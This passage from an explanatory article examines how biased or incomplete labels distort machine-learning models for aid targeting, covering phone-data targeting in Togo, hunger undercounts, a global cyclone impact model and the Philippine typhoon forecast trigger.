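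A relief agency would repeat this mistake if it trained a model on past aid spending, which runs low wherever lorries couldn't get through.

Later work showed that adding predictors can make label error worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that a predictor should be left out if, with the other predictors held fixed, it correlates positively with the label and negatively with the true outcome, or the other way round. Suppose two villages have the same recorded damage from past floods, but one is next to the district office and the other is a day's walk away. Officials record less of the damage in the remote village, so it probably suffered more. A model that includes distance will still predict less recorded damage there next time, while a model without it would at least rank the two villages equally.

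Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic copy of the hospital data. They trained one model on 150 predictors and another on the 128 that remained after removing past spending and demographics. Both predicted cost, but at every programme size the smaller model enrolled more patients who turned out to have at least three chronic diseases. The rule is hard to use because an agency has to know, or assume, how the predictor relates to the true outcome, and its records lack that information.

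Removing a sensitive variable such as race offers little protection if other variables reveal it. In experiments on several datasets, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels did the most harm where other variables strongly indicated a person's group.

### Phone data and a purpose-made survey in Togo

The hospital already had health records to compare with cost. Aid agencies seldom have a second set of records, and in Togo someone had to create one. In 2020 the government was extending Novissi, its COVID-19 cash programme, to the country's 100 poorest cantons, and had enough money for 29% of the people there. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues trained a model to identify the poorest phone users from how they used their phones (*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, 2022).

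The 2011 census had no information on wealth, and the latest national survey had reached few households in these cantons. Togo's statistics institute therefore surveyed 8,915 phone users by telephone that September, just before the expansion. The interviews couldn't cover consumption, so the benchmark was a proxy means test, a score that estimates consumption from facts such as a household's assets and captures about 48% of the variation. The researchers also simulated a nationwide programme using a field survey from 2018 and 2019. Its three-hour interviews did measure consumption, and 4,171 of the households could be matched to phone records.

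The table gives each method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% that it passes over.

| Method | Rural programme, against proxy means test | Nationwide simulation, against consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest phone spending | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, the programme's first rule | 78% | 76% |
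| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Asset index | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | Used as benchmark | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone model beat every feasible alternative in the rural programme, though it still missed more than half of the poorest. Nationwide its lead mostly disappeared, and the proxy means test did much better but needed a household register that Togo didn't have. The asset index worked quite well across the whole country but was no better than a lottery in the poor cantons, which is a reason for caution about using such an index as a training label. One likely reason for the poor result there is that the index from the phone survey depended mainly on whether a household had a toilet, a radio and a motorcycle.

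The survey included people whom the model would reject, so the researchers could count the poor people among them. Payment records could not have produced these figures, because they cover only people who applied and were accepted. The survey did not reach people without phones, and only about half of rural people had a phone in the earlier field survey, so the 53% understates how many of the poorest the programme missed. That figure also measures error against the proxy means test, so it leaves out the gap between that test and consumption.

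Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has another limit for disaster relief, because the people a disaster hits hardest may not be the poorest. They suggest training a model to find those whose consumption fell the most.

### When the experts undercount

Expert judgement can seem a safer source of ground truth than a register or a survey score. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is the main international system for rating hunger, and it guides about $6 billion of aid a year. In each country, analysts from UN agencies, charities and local institutions meet in private, weigh several survey indicators and agree on how many people are in each of five phases. An area counts as "in crisis", and in urgent need of help, if at least 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse.

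Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, found that these groups undercount people in crisis, though donors have long suspected them of inflating the numbers to attract money. The researchers examined 9,394 area assessments from 2017 to 2023, most of which round the share of people in crisis to the nearest 5%. There were 46% more areas at 15%, just below the line, than a smooth curve would predict, and fewer than expected at 25% and 30%. For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers also had the survey indicators the analysts had used. A simple average of the indicators implied 293.1 million people in phase 3 or worse, while the official total was 226.9 million, so by that comparison the analysts missed more than one in five.

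Nobody observes true hunger, so the average could be wrong. Analysts may know that an indicator is misleading in their country. Eating wild foods, for example, is ordinary in some places and a sign of desperation in others. Lentz and colleagues dropped each indicator in turn and still found an undercount. The evidence that analysts lower their figures near the threshold is stronger than the evidence for the total of 66 million uncounted people, because there is no reason for real hunger levels to bunch just below an administrative threshold. But the bunching accounts for only about 6.5% of that total, and the rest depends on whether the average measures hunger well.

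The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed. In a UCSB article, co-author Baylis suggests that committees fear accusations of exaggeration and so "when in doubt, they undercount". A model trained on their classifications would learn to rank areas with conflicting evidence too low, and would score better for doing so when tested against those same classifications.

### How to test a label

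*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats the choice of label as a measurement problem, like those psychologists face when they study something they can't observe directly. The simplest test is to compare the label with an independent measure of welfare in places that have both. Agreement matters most near the funding cut-off, so an overall correlation isn't enough. In Sri Lanka, the asset index and consumption poverty had an overall correlation of 0.65, but their rankings differed by an average of 28 percentile points in the middle third of divisions, compared with 13 among the poorest and richest. An agency that could fund half the country would therefore set its cut-off in the middle third, where the label was least reliable.

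The measure also has to be independent of the model. Nowak's aid-scoring model, for instance, has correlations of 0.70 to 0.80 with a standard food-consumption score on three of four household surveys. But Nowak notes that the food score is one of the model's inputs, which accounts for some of the correlation.

When two measures disagree, either may be wrong. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares the households that community meetings in Bangladesh chose as the poorest with the results of a consumption survey. The meetings found 26% of roughly the poorest fifth, compared with 32% for phone data, 52% for a proxy means test and 21% for random choice. The meetings were also about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a household headed by a widow or widower than a similar household with the same consumption. That may be a mistake, or the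 neighbours may have recognised a hardship that consumption doesn't measure.

Another test is whether equal label values mean equal hardship across groups. Among places with L = 30%, the average of T should be the same whether most families own their homes or rent them. Suppose a survey two months after a flood finds that, among villages with that label, 20% of households are skipping meals in owner villages and 45% in tenant villages. The label then understates hardship among tenants. If 45% of households in owner villages skip meals only when the flood has destroyed 60% of the houses, a tenant village with L = 30% should rank alongside an owner village with L = 60%.

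Analysts should run this test on the label itself, because a model's predictions can match the label in every group and still be wrong about the outcome. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether doctors have diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The model included race and ethnicity as predictors, but it still underestimated the risk of diabetes as measured by blood tests and diagnoses together. The underestimates were largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

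An agency without a welfare survey can still find out how much label error it would take to change its ranking. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) describes models of how the true outcome turns into the recorded one, which let analysts vary the assumptions and see how the predictions change. Suppose the register lists 20% of the homes in a village of makeshift housing as destroyed, and the funding line is 30%. If officials missed at most a quarter of the destroyed homes, the true figure is no higher than 27% and the village stays below the line. If they could have missed half, the true figure could be 40%, and someone should visit before the agency rules the village out.

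## How data availability distorts a ranking

Villages can end up in the wrong order when officials miss a larger share of destroyed homes in some villages than in others. If officials missed the same share everywhere, the totals would be too low but the order would still be right. A model trained on an official register of damage learns a mix of how much harm a place suffers and how likely that harm is to be recorded (its data availability), and analysts can't separate the two using the register alone.

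### Why a good fit can give the wrong order

Let H be the number of people a flood harms in a place, and let R be 1 if someone reports the harm and 0 if nobody does. Many databases store unreported harm as zero, so the label is L = R × H. With enough data, a model that minimises squared error predicts the average label among places with the same features x:

E[L | x] = E[R × H | x] = P(R = 1 | x) × E[H | x]

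Here E means an average and P a probability. The last step assumes that, among places with the same features, reporting doesn't depend on how much harm there was. Under that assumption, a well-fitted model predicts the true harm multiplied by the probability of a report.

Suppose every flood harms 4,000 people in place A and 6,000 in place B. Reports get through from A after 90% of floods and from B after 50%. The model predicts 3,600 for A and 3,000 for B, so A ranks first although B has more victims. The order flips because A's reporting rate is 1.8 times B's, while B has only 1.5 times as many victims as A.

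When backtested against the same register, this model scores better than one that predicts the true figures. Its typical error (the root mean squared error) across the two places is about 2,285 people, compared with about 3,130 for the accurate model, which would be scored as 6,000 too high in B after every unreported flood. The gap is wider if officials always reach B but count only half its victims. The register then shows 3,000 after every flood, so a model that predicts 3,000 for B has no measured error there, while one that predicts the true 6,000 is scored as 3,000 too high.

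### Leaving out the unreported floods

Analysts can instead treat unreported floods as missing and leave them out of the training data. The model then averages only the reported floods, which gives 4,000 for A and 6,000 for B. That is the right order, though the model has fewer examples from B.

This also depends on reporting being unrelated to harm. Suppose half the floods in B harm 3,000 people and half harm 9,000, for an average of 6,000, and the large ones wash out the road. If reports get through after 90% of the small floods and 10% of the large ones, the average reported flood in B harms 3,600 people, and A comes first again. If the unreported floods were stored as zeros, the prediction for B would be 1,800. Large disasters can also attract more reporters. If reports got through after 10% of the small floods and 90% of the large ones, the average reported flood in B would harm 8,400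 people, which is above the true average.

Analysts also have to know which zeros are real. If they drop every zero, they throw away the floods that did no harm. A place that suffers in one flood out of ten then looks as badly off as a place that suffers just as much in each of the ten.

### Clouds, phones and the inspection loop

Satellite images also distort a ranking when software records hidden ground as undamaged. If 1,000 buildings collapse, spread evenly across a district, and cloud hides half of the district, the map shows only 500. Analysts can avoid this by giving hidden ground its own code.

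Phone data are harder to correct. Suppose 1,000 people flee a village where 30% own a phone, and 500 flee a town where 80% do. The network detects 300 moving phones from the village and 400 from the town. If the village's phone mast also loses power, its phones disappear from the data, and analysts can't tell whether people left, stayed or their phones ran out of battery.

The gaps can grow once an agency uses the model to decide where to inspect damage. Suppose each flood destroys 1,000 houses in North district and 1,500 in South district. Local officials record 60% of the losses in North and 30% in South, so after the first flood the register lists 600 destroyed houses in North and 450 in South. The model ranks North first, and after each later flood the agency sends its only inspection team there, which finds 90% of the losses. After three more floods, North's average recorded loss per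 flood has risen to 825 houses, while South's is still 450.

The gap between the districts grew from 150 houses to 375 in favor of the less damaged one, although nothing about the floods had changed. Each visit also seems to confirm the model, because the team finds 900 destroyed houses where the model sent it. The team would have found 1,350 on a single visit to South. The agency can break this feedback loop by also inspecting places that rank low, provided its analysts correct for how it chose them.

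### A cyclone model for 72 countries

Several of these problems occur together in a model that Moss, Mejova and colleagues published in April 2026 in *Global Sub-national Impact-based Forecasting for Tropical Cyclones Using Open Data*. The team included staff from OCHA's data centre and the Netherlands Red Cross's 510 initiative. The model predicts the share of people that a tropical cyclone will affect in grid squares about 11 km across, then adds up the squares in each province. Its labels are EM-DAT's counts of affected people from 2000 to 2022.

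The team kept 780 of 922 records, each covering one cyclone in one country. A record needed at least 100 affected people and a report that located the harm below national level, so cyclones with poorly located victims were excluded. Within the records it kept, the team counted zero people affected in any province without a report, which accounted for 25,185 of the 29,427 pairs of province and cyclone (86%). In another 3,624 pairs, up to 15% of people were affected. In the remaining 618, more than 15% were affected, which the team classed as severe.

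EM-DAT seldom gives figures for areas smaller than a province, so the team spread each province's total over its grid squares in proportion to population. Suppose a cyclone affects 20,000 people in a province of 200,000, all of them in a coastal district of 40,000. The true share is 50% in the coastal district and zero elsewhere, but every square gets a label of 10%. A model can't learn from these labels that the coast was hit harder than inland areas, and analysts can't use them to check whether it ranks communities within the province correctly.

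The team left river flood maps and a regional index of human development out for every country because some countries lacked the data. The flood maps had no data for 22 of the 72 countries, partly because they excluded the small river basins typical of islands, and the index was missing for 19. Two provinces with the same wind, rain, terrain and settlement pattern can therefore get the same prediction even if one is far poorer.

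Some evidence suggests that leaving out local data has little effect on a model's performance. *Towards a global impact-based forecasting model for tropical cyclones* describes an earlier model for the Philippines that performed about as well with only globally available predictors as with local ones added. But that test covered 39 typhoons in one country and measured success against recorded damage, so it can't show how much a poverty measure would help where much of the damage goes unrecorded.

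The model works in two stages, both of which use XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. A classifier predicts whether a square will have any impact. If it does, a regression trained only on squares with recorded impact estimates the share of people affected. Harm that nobody reported therefore enters mainly through the classifier. Suppose a square has an 80% chance of harm and a 50% chance that someone reports it. The recorded chance is 40%, which is below the classifier's cut-off of 50%, so the model would predict no impact at all. (The team thinned out the zeros before training, which raises these probabilities but doesn't remove the difference between well and badly reported places.)

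### How well the cyclone model did

Moss and colleagues compared the model with simpler rules. One assigns each country the median share of people affected in its past cyclones. Another counts everyone as affected wherever sustained winds exceed 33 metres per second, roughly hurricane force. F1 in the table combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

| Method | Any impact: precision | Any impact: recall | Any impact: F1 | Severe impact: precision | Severe impact: recall | Severe impact: F1 |
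|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's past median | 14% | 95% | 0.25 | 4% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Wind rule | 57% | 17% | 0.27 | 22% | 44% | 0.30 |
| Two-stage model | 30% | 68% | 0.42 | 15% | 50% | 0.23 |

The model was much better than the wind rule at finding provinces with any recorded impact, but it raised more false alarms. For severe impact, the wind rule had the higher F1. The wind rule also has an advantage that the scores don't measure, because it uses only wind and population, so a history of poor reporting can't lower a province's place in its ranking.

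Another rule multiplied the population exposed to strong wind by the country's past median. It found only about 1% of the severe cases but had the smallest average error of all the methods, 1.6 percentage points compared with 3.7 for the two-stage model. Most provinces in the data have little or no recorded impact, so a method can get a low average error by predicting almost no impact.

Part of the two-stage model's advantage may come from its rainfall data. In 2016, Tropical Storm Matthew brought 508 mm of rain to Saint Lucia, but the wind rule missed the island because winds stayed below its threshold. The model flagged it. A simple rule that included rain might have done so too, but the team didn't test one.

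These scores come from holding out one cyclone at a time and training on all the others, including later ones. The team also ran a walk-forward test, which is closer to real use because it trains only on earlier cyclones. Recall for any impact was about 70% even with only a few years of data. Recall for severe impact matched the main test only around 2018, after 18 years of records. A country that starts keeping good records now may therefore wait a long time before a model can learn much from them about its worst storms.

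Precision was low in both tests until it rose in 2018 to 2023. The team suggests that climate patterns or the relationships between predictors may have changed, but hasn't investigated. Better recording could also explain the rise, since a correct alert counts as false when nobody records the harm.

The team also replaced the observed storm tracks with real forecasts for 26 of the records. Scores stayed broadly similar with forecasts issued up to 72 hours before landfall. This is weak evidence about forecasting, though, because the test still used observed rainfall, some of which had not yet fallen when the forecasts were issued, and because all 26 records were from the western North Pacific.

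Referees raised the problem of missing reports in the public review of *Global Sub-national Impact-based Forecasting for Tropical Cyclones Using Open Data* (2026). One objected that a missing report should not automatically count as zero harm. Kyriaki Kalimeri, replying for the team in September 2026, agreed that counting it as zero is only a working assumption and that the team cannot tell from the data how large the resulting bias is or in which direction it runs. The team plans to call these cases "no reported impact" in the revised paper.

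The assumption affects how to read the false alarms. Of the model's 2,101 severe alerts, 309 matched a severe record, 554 were for provinces with a smaller recorded impact and 1,238 were for provinces with no recorded impact. If a tenth of those 1,238 provinces had suffered severe harm that went unrecorded, precision would be 21% instead of 15%, and most severe alerts would still be false. The test also provides very little evidence about the places with the fewest records. In the Australian region the model found no severe cases, but only one of the 15 records there included a severely affected province.

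### Removing the count of past disasters

One of the model's leading predictors is the number of cyclones with recorded impact in the same place over the previous five years. A high count can mean that an area is exposed and fragile, or that its officials file reports. Moss and colleagues warn that areas with a stronger reporting history will get higher predictions, and that predictions where data are sparse "may understate risk".

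The count could also become self-reinforcing. An international appeal can bring a small disaster into EM-DAT, so agencies that used the model to decide where to appeal could raise the count in the places it already ranks highly.

The team's analysis of the predictors supports the warning only in part. In the regression, the count of past events and wind speed contributed most to the predictions. For the classifier, the paper contradicts itself. In the main text, a low count lowers the predicted chance of impact, but in Appendix E, a high count lowers it. In replies, Kalimeri accepts the pattern in the appendix and lists possible causes, including reporting practices and communities adapting after earlier storms. The data can't show which is right, so it isn't certain that the count lowers predictions for badly recorded places at both stages.

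Appendix E also reports results for the model retrained without the count. F1 for any impact barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41. F1 for severe impact rose from 0.23 to 0.28, because a gain in precision from 15% to 20% outweighed a fall in recall from 50% to 44%. The retrained model raised about 700 fewer false severe alerts but missed about 37 more of the 618 severe cases. An agency that has to pay for every alert would probably prefer the version without the count, but one that mainly fears missing a disaster might not.

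Dropping the count reduced accuracy only slightly, which makes it easier to justify. But the versions with and without the count were tested against the same records, so the comparison can't show which one treats badly recorded places more fairly. Kalimeri describes dropping the count as an option where reporting bias is a concern, not as a proven remedy.

Even in theory, dropping reporting history as a predictor may not correct the ranking. If A and B differ only in reporting history, a model without it predicts 3,300 for both, so they tie and B still doesn't rank first. If B is also more rural or more mountainous, those features can act as proxies for reporting history, and A may still rank first.

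### Making errors equal in Bangladesh

A more ambitious remedy is to train the model so that it can't identify a place's region. Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, tried this for the 2022 floods in Bangladesh. They used data on 87 subdistricts, 70 for training and 17 for testing. The label was economic damage, taken from the government's post-disaster needs assessment.

Adversarial debiasing uses a neural network with three parts. The first compresses each subdistrict's features into a short summary, the second predicts damage from the summary, and the third predicts the district from it. Training adjusts the summary to make the damage prediction more accurate and the district prediction less accurate, so the summary should end up containing little that identifies the district.

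Overall accuracy fell slightly. The model explained 78% of the variation in damage, down from 81%, and its average error rose from $2.64 million to $2.89 million. But the gap in average error between the Haor wetlands in the north-east and the other areas shrank by 43%, from $1.18 million to $0.67 million. Yesmin and Akter present this as evidence that aid would reach the places in greatest need.

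When damage records are incomplete, a model can have a smaller gap in error between regions and still rank communities in the wrong order. Suppose floods cause $10 million of damage in a wetland subdistrict and $7 million in one elsewhere, but officials record only $5 million in the wetlands and all $7 million elsewhere. A model that predicts $6 million and $8 million is off by $1 million from the record in both places, so the regional gap is zero, but it ranks the two in the wrong order. A model that predicts the true damage ranks them correctly but has a gap of $5 million. Yesmin and Akter acknowledge that the government's assessment may undercount remote areas, which would make the regional gap misleading in this way.

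A gap in error between regions can also close because predictions get worse in one of them. In the study's regional breakdown, average error fell from $3.50 million to $2.89 million in the wetlands but rose from $2.12 million to $2.89 million elsewhere. By those figures, the gap fell from $1.38 million to zero, which doesn't match the reported fall from $1.18 million to $0.67 million.

The study also measures the largest difference between districts in average predicted damage, which fell by 42%. A smaller difference isn't necessarily better here either. Sunamganj district was 94% under water and suffered $159.6 million of damage, far more than the others. A model would get a perfect score of zero only if it predicted the same average damage for Sunamganj as for a district that the flood barely touched.

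The debiased model significantly changed the rank of 12 of the 17 test subdistricts (about 71%). One in Sunamganj, with a poverty rate of 43% and $14.2 million of damage, moved up from 14th to 6th. That may well be an improvement, but the study has no independent measure of need to confirm it. It also has no data on past aid, so it can't show that the new ranking corrects earlier neglect. The model's predictors include counts of damaged roads and wells, which an agency wouldn't have in full when it needed to act.

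There are also reasons to doubt the damage data. Yesmin and Akter describe the government's damage figures as district totals and don't explain how they obtained figures for 87 subdistricts. They report an average of $8.14 million per subdistrict, which adds up to about $708 million, but they give the total as $405.5 million. *FairHealth* (Yesmin, 2026), a paper on a software library that includes the method, repeats the main results. However, it gives the damage in the place that moved to 6th as $159.6 million, which is the figure for the whole district.

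Adversarial debiasing can make errors more equal, but it needs a trustworthy measure of damage, and a register with uneven gaps doesn't provide one. This study therefore doesn't justify Yesmin's confidence, expressed in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, that the tools for fairer relief already exist and only the decision to use them is missing.

### Estimating what nobody reported

The most direct remedy is to divide each community's reported figure by its estimated reporting rate. In the example, this gives 3,600 ÷ 0.9 = 4,000 for A and 3,000 ÷ 0.5 = 6,000 for B, which correctly ranks B above A. However, the reporting rate is hard to estimate without already knowing the true harm.

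Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that counts of reported incidents alone can't separate how often incidents happen from how often people report them. They use duplicate reports to separate the two for fallen trees and similar problems that residents report to a city. The first report shows that a fallen tree exists, and the number of further reports about the same tree shows how readily people in that area report.

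One way to estimate how long incidents go unreported is to assume that reports about each incident arrive at random at a steady rate λ. The estimate of λ is the total number of reports after each incident's first, divided by the total time from those first reports to the end of observation. If 100 fallen trees in one area draw 200 further reports over a combined 1,000 days, λ is 0.2 a day, and a fallen tree waits on average 1/λ, or 5 days, for its first report. If 100 trees in another area draw only 50 further reports over the same combined time, λ is 0.05 a day and the average wait is 20 days.

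Under the same assumption, the chance that nobody ever reports a tree that lies there for T days is e^(−λT). If T is 20 days, that chance is 2% in the first area and 37% in the second. So 100 reported trees would mean about 102 fallen trees in the first area and about 158 in the second.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York and more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, even for similar incidents. In New York, reporting was faster in richer and more densely populated areas, and in areas where more people had degrees or were white. The researchers also checked their estimates against storms, when the time trees fell is roughly known. This check is far better evidence than a smaller gap in error, because it used information from outside the reports. New York's parks department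 is using the results to change how it responds.

This method is harder to apply to disaster losses. Many people may report a collapsed bridge, but a family's ruined grain store gets one report or none. If one official sends a single report for each village, there are no duplicates to count. The assumption of a steady reporting rate is also doubtful after a flood, when phones fail and people have more urgent things to do. Copies of a forwarded message also can't be counted as independent reports.

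Agencies might estimate how many damaged villages are missing from their data by comparing separate lists, a method long used to count animals. Suppose local officials list 60 damaged villages, Red Cross volunteers list 50, and 30 villages are on both lists. The volunteers found half of the officials' villages. If they also found half of all damaged villages, the total is about 100, of which about 20 are on neither list. This works only if the lists are independent. A washed-out road keeps both groups away from the same villages, so the lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low.

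An agency may not need an exact rate to rank two places. If A's reporting rate is 90%, B comes first as long as its rate is below 75%, because 3,000 ÷ 0.75 equals A's corrected figure of 4,000. Staff who know B may be confident that its rate is below 75% even if they can't say whether it is 40% or 60%. But no rate can correct a prediction of zero, since zero divided by any rate is still zero. In the ten-village flood, the register had no losses for F and G, so the agency could learn of their destroyed houses only from another source or by sending someone to look.

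## Red Cross and UN forecast models and how they have been checked

Since 2019, the Philippine Red Cross has acted on forecasts from the typhoon model described earlier, which predicts the share of houses a storm will destroy. OCHA adopted the model in 2021. Outside experts have reviewed it, and researchers have tested it on past storms.

### From a storm forecast to a payout

The model grew out of a volunteer project at 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross. After Typhoon Haima in 2016, 510's Jannis Visser was in the Philippines helping plan shelter aid and found little usable information on which places were most vulnerable. Volunteers then built a "priority index" that combined storm and damage data with measures of vulnerability, according to Anticipation Hub's *Impact Based Forecasting for typhoons in the Philippines*. Visser reasoned that "with equal damage" socially vulnerable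 people need more help.

The trigger model that 510 built next predicts only damage. It uses poverty only to help predict how many houses will collapse. If two municipalities have the same predicted damage, the model gives the poorer one no priority.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) forecasts each storm many times from slightly different starting conditions. For each run, 510's software calculates the wind, the rain and the distance from the storm's track in every municipality. It adds local facts such as slope, coastline, landslide zones and building materials, for about 40 predictors in all. The model uses these to predict the percentage of houses destroyed in each municipality, and adding up the destroyed houses gives a total for the run. If 12 of 20 runs end with more than 80,000 destroyed houses, the estimated chance of that much damage is 60%. The fund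 releases money once the chance and the number of houses pass an agreed threshold.

The damage labels come from the Philippine social welfare department, whose staff mark each damaged house as partially or fully damaged. When a municipality had no damage figure, 510 entered zero if wind stayed below 25 metres per second and rain below 50 mm, and otherwise dropped the record, according to *Towards a global impact-based forecasting model for tropical cyclones*. This is more careful than the global cyclone model, which counts every missing report as zero, but it can still mislead if the worst-hit places didn't report. The department's mark also determines whether a family qualifies for shelter aid, so people have a reason to press for the higher category.

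### How agencies set the threshold

OCHA compared three typhoon models before its pilot. According to Anticipation Hub, it chose 510's model because the Red Cross had already used it several times and because sharing a model would help agencies coordinate. These reasons are sensible, but they aren't evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

For 2021 and 2022, the pilot set aside $7.5 million for the Bicol and Eastern Visayas regions. OCHA's *Philippines* gives the trigger as a range, from a 50% chance that a storm would destroy 80,000 houses to a 95% chance that it would destroy at least 5,000. The forecast had to reach this range at least 72 hours before landfall. The table applies the rule to three invented storms, each with 20 forecast runs.

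| Houses destroyed in the 20 runs | Average | Does the fund pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 in ten runs, none in ten | 45,000 | Yes |
| 6,000 in 19 runs, none in one | 5,700 | Yes |
| 150,000 in eight runs, 1,000 in twelve | 60,600 | No |

On average, the third storm threatens more than ten times as many houses as the second, but it doesn't trigger a payment because its chance of severe damage is only 40%. The rule keeps the agency from paying for storms that probably won't do much harm, but the money doesn't always go to the storm with the greatest expected damage.

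*Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) treats the choice of whether to act early as a cost-loss problem, in which the gains from acting correctly have to outweigh the losses from acting wrongly or failing to act. Suppose a $100 package sent before a storm averts 250 units of harm if the storm hits and none if it misses, while the same $100 would avert 150 units in some later response. If p is the chance that the storm hits, acting early is better when 250p > 150, or when p is above 60%. Cash can still help a poor family when the storm misses. If it does 50 units of good in that case, the condition becomes 250p + 50(1 − p) > 150, and the threshold falls to 50%.

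OCHA bases its current thresholds on how often they would be met. *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025) sets a separate threshold for the number of destroyed houses for each of three regions. OCHA expects the forecast to reach the action trigger about once in 3.4 years, or a chance of about 29% in any one year. Setting thresholds by frequency makes spending easier to plan, but it doesn't show that aid does the most good at that frequency.

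The Philippine Red Cross has three triggers, any one of which is enough. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2024) lists them as follows, all for 72 hours before landfall.

| Source of forecast | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 510 model, by municipality | At least three municipalities in one province with 10% of houses damaged |
| 510 model, national total | 50% chance of over 200,000 houses destroyed, 60% of over 160,000, 70% of over 90,000, or 80% of over 50,000 |
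| PAGASA, the national weather service | Winds of 185 km/h in the listed parts of Luzon and the Visayas, or 118 km/h in the Caraga and Davao regions |

Volunteers need the 72 hours to deliver and install kits that strengthen roofs and walls. Waiting would give them a better forecast but less time to do this work. Thompson and Gibbins list three ways to deal with this tradeoff: working faster, accepting a less certain forecast, or improving the forecast.

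The Red Cross maps the chance that a storm will pass within 50 km of a municipality, but the ECMWF's three-day forecasts of a storm's position have been off by an average of 150 to 200 km in recent years. A storm's strength is uncertain too. Of the 522 cyclones that made landfall in the Philippines from 1951 to 2020, 146 intensified rapidly, and UNDRR acknowledges that the model can't identify such storms 72 hours ahead.

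After a trigger is met, staff still have to choose municipalities within the province. They consider the model's predicted damage alongside the capacity of the local Red Cross chapter and government, road access, what staff see on the ground, the availability of volunteers and suppliers, and whether recipients have already registered. Most of the other factors favour places where the Red Cross is well organised. That is defensible, because a kit is useless if nobody can install it, but it means that an accurate model doesn't guarantee a good final list.

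### What OCHA's peer review found

OCHA has a peer review framework for predictive models in humanitarian work. Its review of 510's model ran from September 2021 to July 2022 and drew on four documents: a description of the model, a technical evaluation, a plan of the actions it would trigger, and an ethical assessment. An expert from Leiden University completed the technical evaluation, and one from the London School of Economics completed the ethical assessment. The pilot began in 2021, so OCHA could have released funds based on the model before the review ended.

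The Netherlands Red Cross' *Model Report* (2022) concludes that the model "does not perform well at predicting really low and really high damage". In later tests, several versions still predicted too much damage where it was light and too little where it was severe, mainly because severe cases are rare in the training data. Such predictions can still rank municipalities correctly, but they will cross a fixed threshold too rarely when a storm is severe.

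For Typhoon Goni in 2020, the model did not predict an extreme event until a few hours before landfall. For Typhoon Phanfone in 2019, the forecast reached the trigger only 12 hours ahead, too late to plan any action. The reviewers asked OCHA to state how much of the decision depended on the model and to prepare for its failure. They also noted that a forecast takes several hours to run, so the storm data it uses may be out of date by the time it finishes.

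The poverty data were too coarse to show whether the model treated different groups fairly. The plan for using the model mentioned a priority list based on poverty, gender and building material, but the reviewers did not find gender among the model's inputs, a mismatch that an accuracy score would not have revealed.

The reviewers wanted 510 to specify how large an error would be acceptable in the field and how much accuracy varied from one typhoon to the next. 510 had compared its model with a damage curve, which is a fixed relation between wind speed and building damage. The reviewers recommended comparing it with whatever method the Philippine authorities use instead. Error scores for Typhoon Surigae in 2021 were missing.

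Both agencies have since added triggers that don't depend on the model. OCHA's 2025 framework includes an observational trigger, which agencies can confirm at any time in the last 72 hours if PAGASA reports a super typhoon, with winds of at least 185 km/h. This would help with a storm like Goni, although that late, much of the money would pay for a fast response rather than protection. The Red Cross added its PAGASA trigger partly to handle rapid intensification, but that trigger also has a 72-hour deadline, so it helps only if PAGASA forecasts the intensification three days ahead.

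### Scoring hits, misses and false alarms

Analysts score a trigger by sorting its results into hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a flagged place that the storm damaged, a miss is a damaged place that the model did not flag, and a false alarm is a flagged place that the storm did not damage. Forecasters call recall the "probability of detection", and their "false alarm ratio" is one minus precision.

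Neither measure counts places that the model correctly did not flag, because counting them could let a useless trigger score well. About 20 cyclones a year affect the Philippines, and if only one of them warrants a payout, a trigger that never fires is right 95% of the time.

*Evaluating impact-based forecasting models for tropical cyclone anticipatory action* (2025) uses these measures to compare 510's model with a simpler damage-curve model on Typhoon Kammuri, which struck in 2019. The simpler model came from Bangladesh and was adapted to the Philippines. The F1 scores in the table come from Sedhain's 2022 thesis on the same storm and models, *Evaluating the explainability and performance*.

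| Typhoon Kammuri | 510's model | Damage-curve model |
|---|---|---|
| Time of trigger before landfall | 81 hours | 72 hours |
| Recall | 3% | 17% |
| False alarm ratio | 75% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

For every 100 municipalities that Kammuri affected, 510's model flagged about 12, three of them correctly. The simpler model flagged about 28, 17 of them correctly.

The Red Cross activated its protocol for Kammuri, and its volunteers helped people harvest crops early, strengthen houses and move livestock. The decision to act was a success because a damaging typhoon did arrive, but the forecast failed almost completely to identify which municipalities needed help.

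This can happen even when the forecast probabilities are correct. Suppose a storm is certain to wreck ten of the 100 municipalities along a coast, but nobody can tell which ten. The national total is then easy to predict, but each municipality has only a 10% chance of being wrecked. If the model flags places with at least a 50% chance, it flags none. If the threshold is 10%, it flags all 100, so recall is 100% and the false alarm ratio is 90%. The Kammuri researchers built an interactive portal where users can change the threshold, the lead time and the allowance for forecast uncertainty, and see how the scores change.

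Sedhain found that neither model improved as landfall approached, and attributes this to Typhoon Kammuri straying far from its forecast track. That can't fully explain it, because the damage-curve model did no better even with data on the storm's actual path. One erratic typhoon is also too little evidence to prefer the simpler model. UNDRR reports that 510's model beat a damage curve on historical typhoons, and the Kammuri researchers call for a statistical analysis of many storms.

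### A finer grid and a larger test

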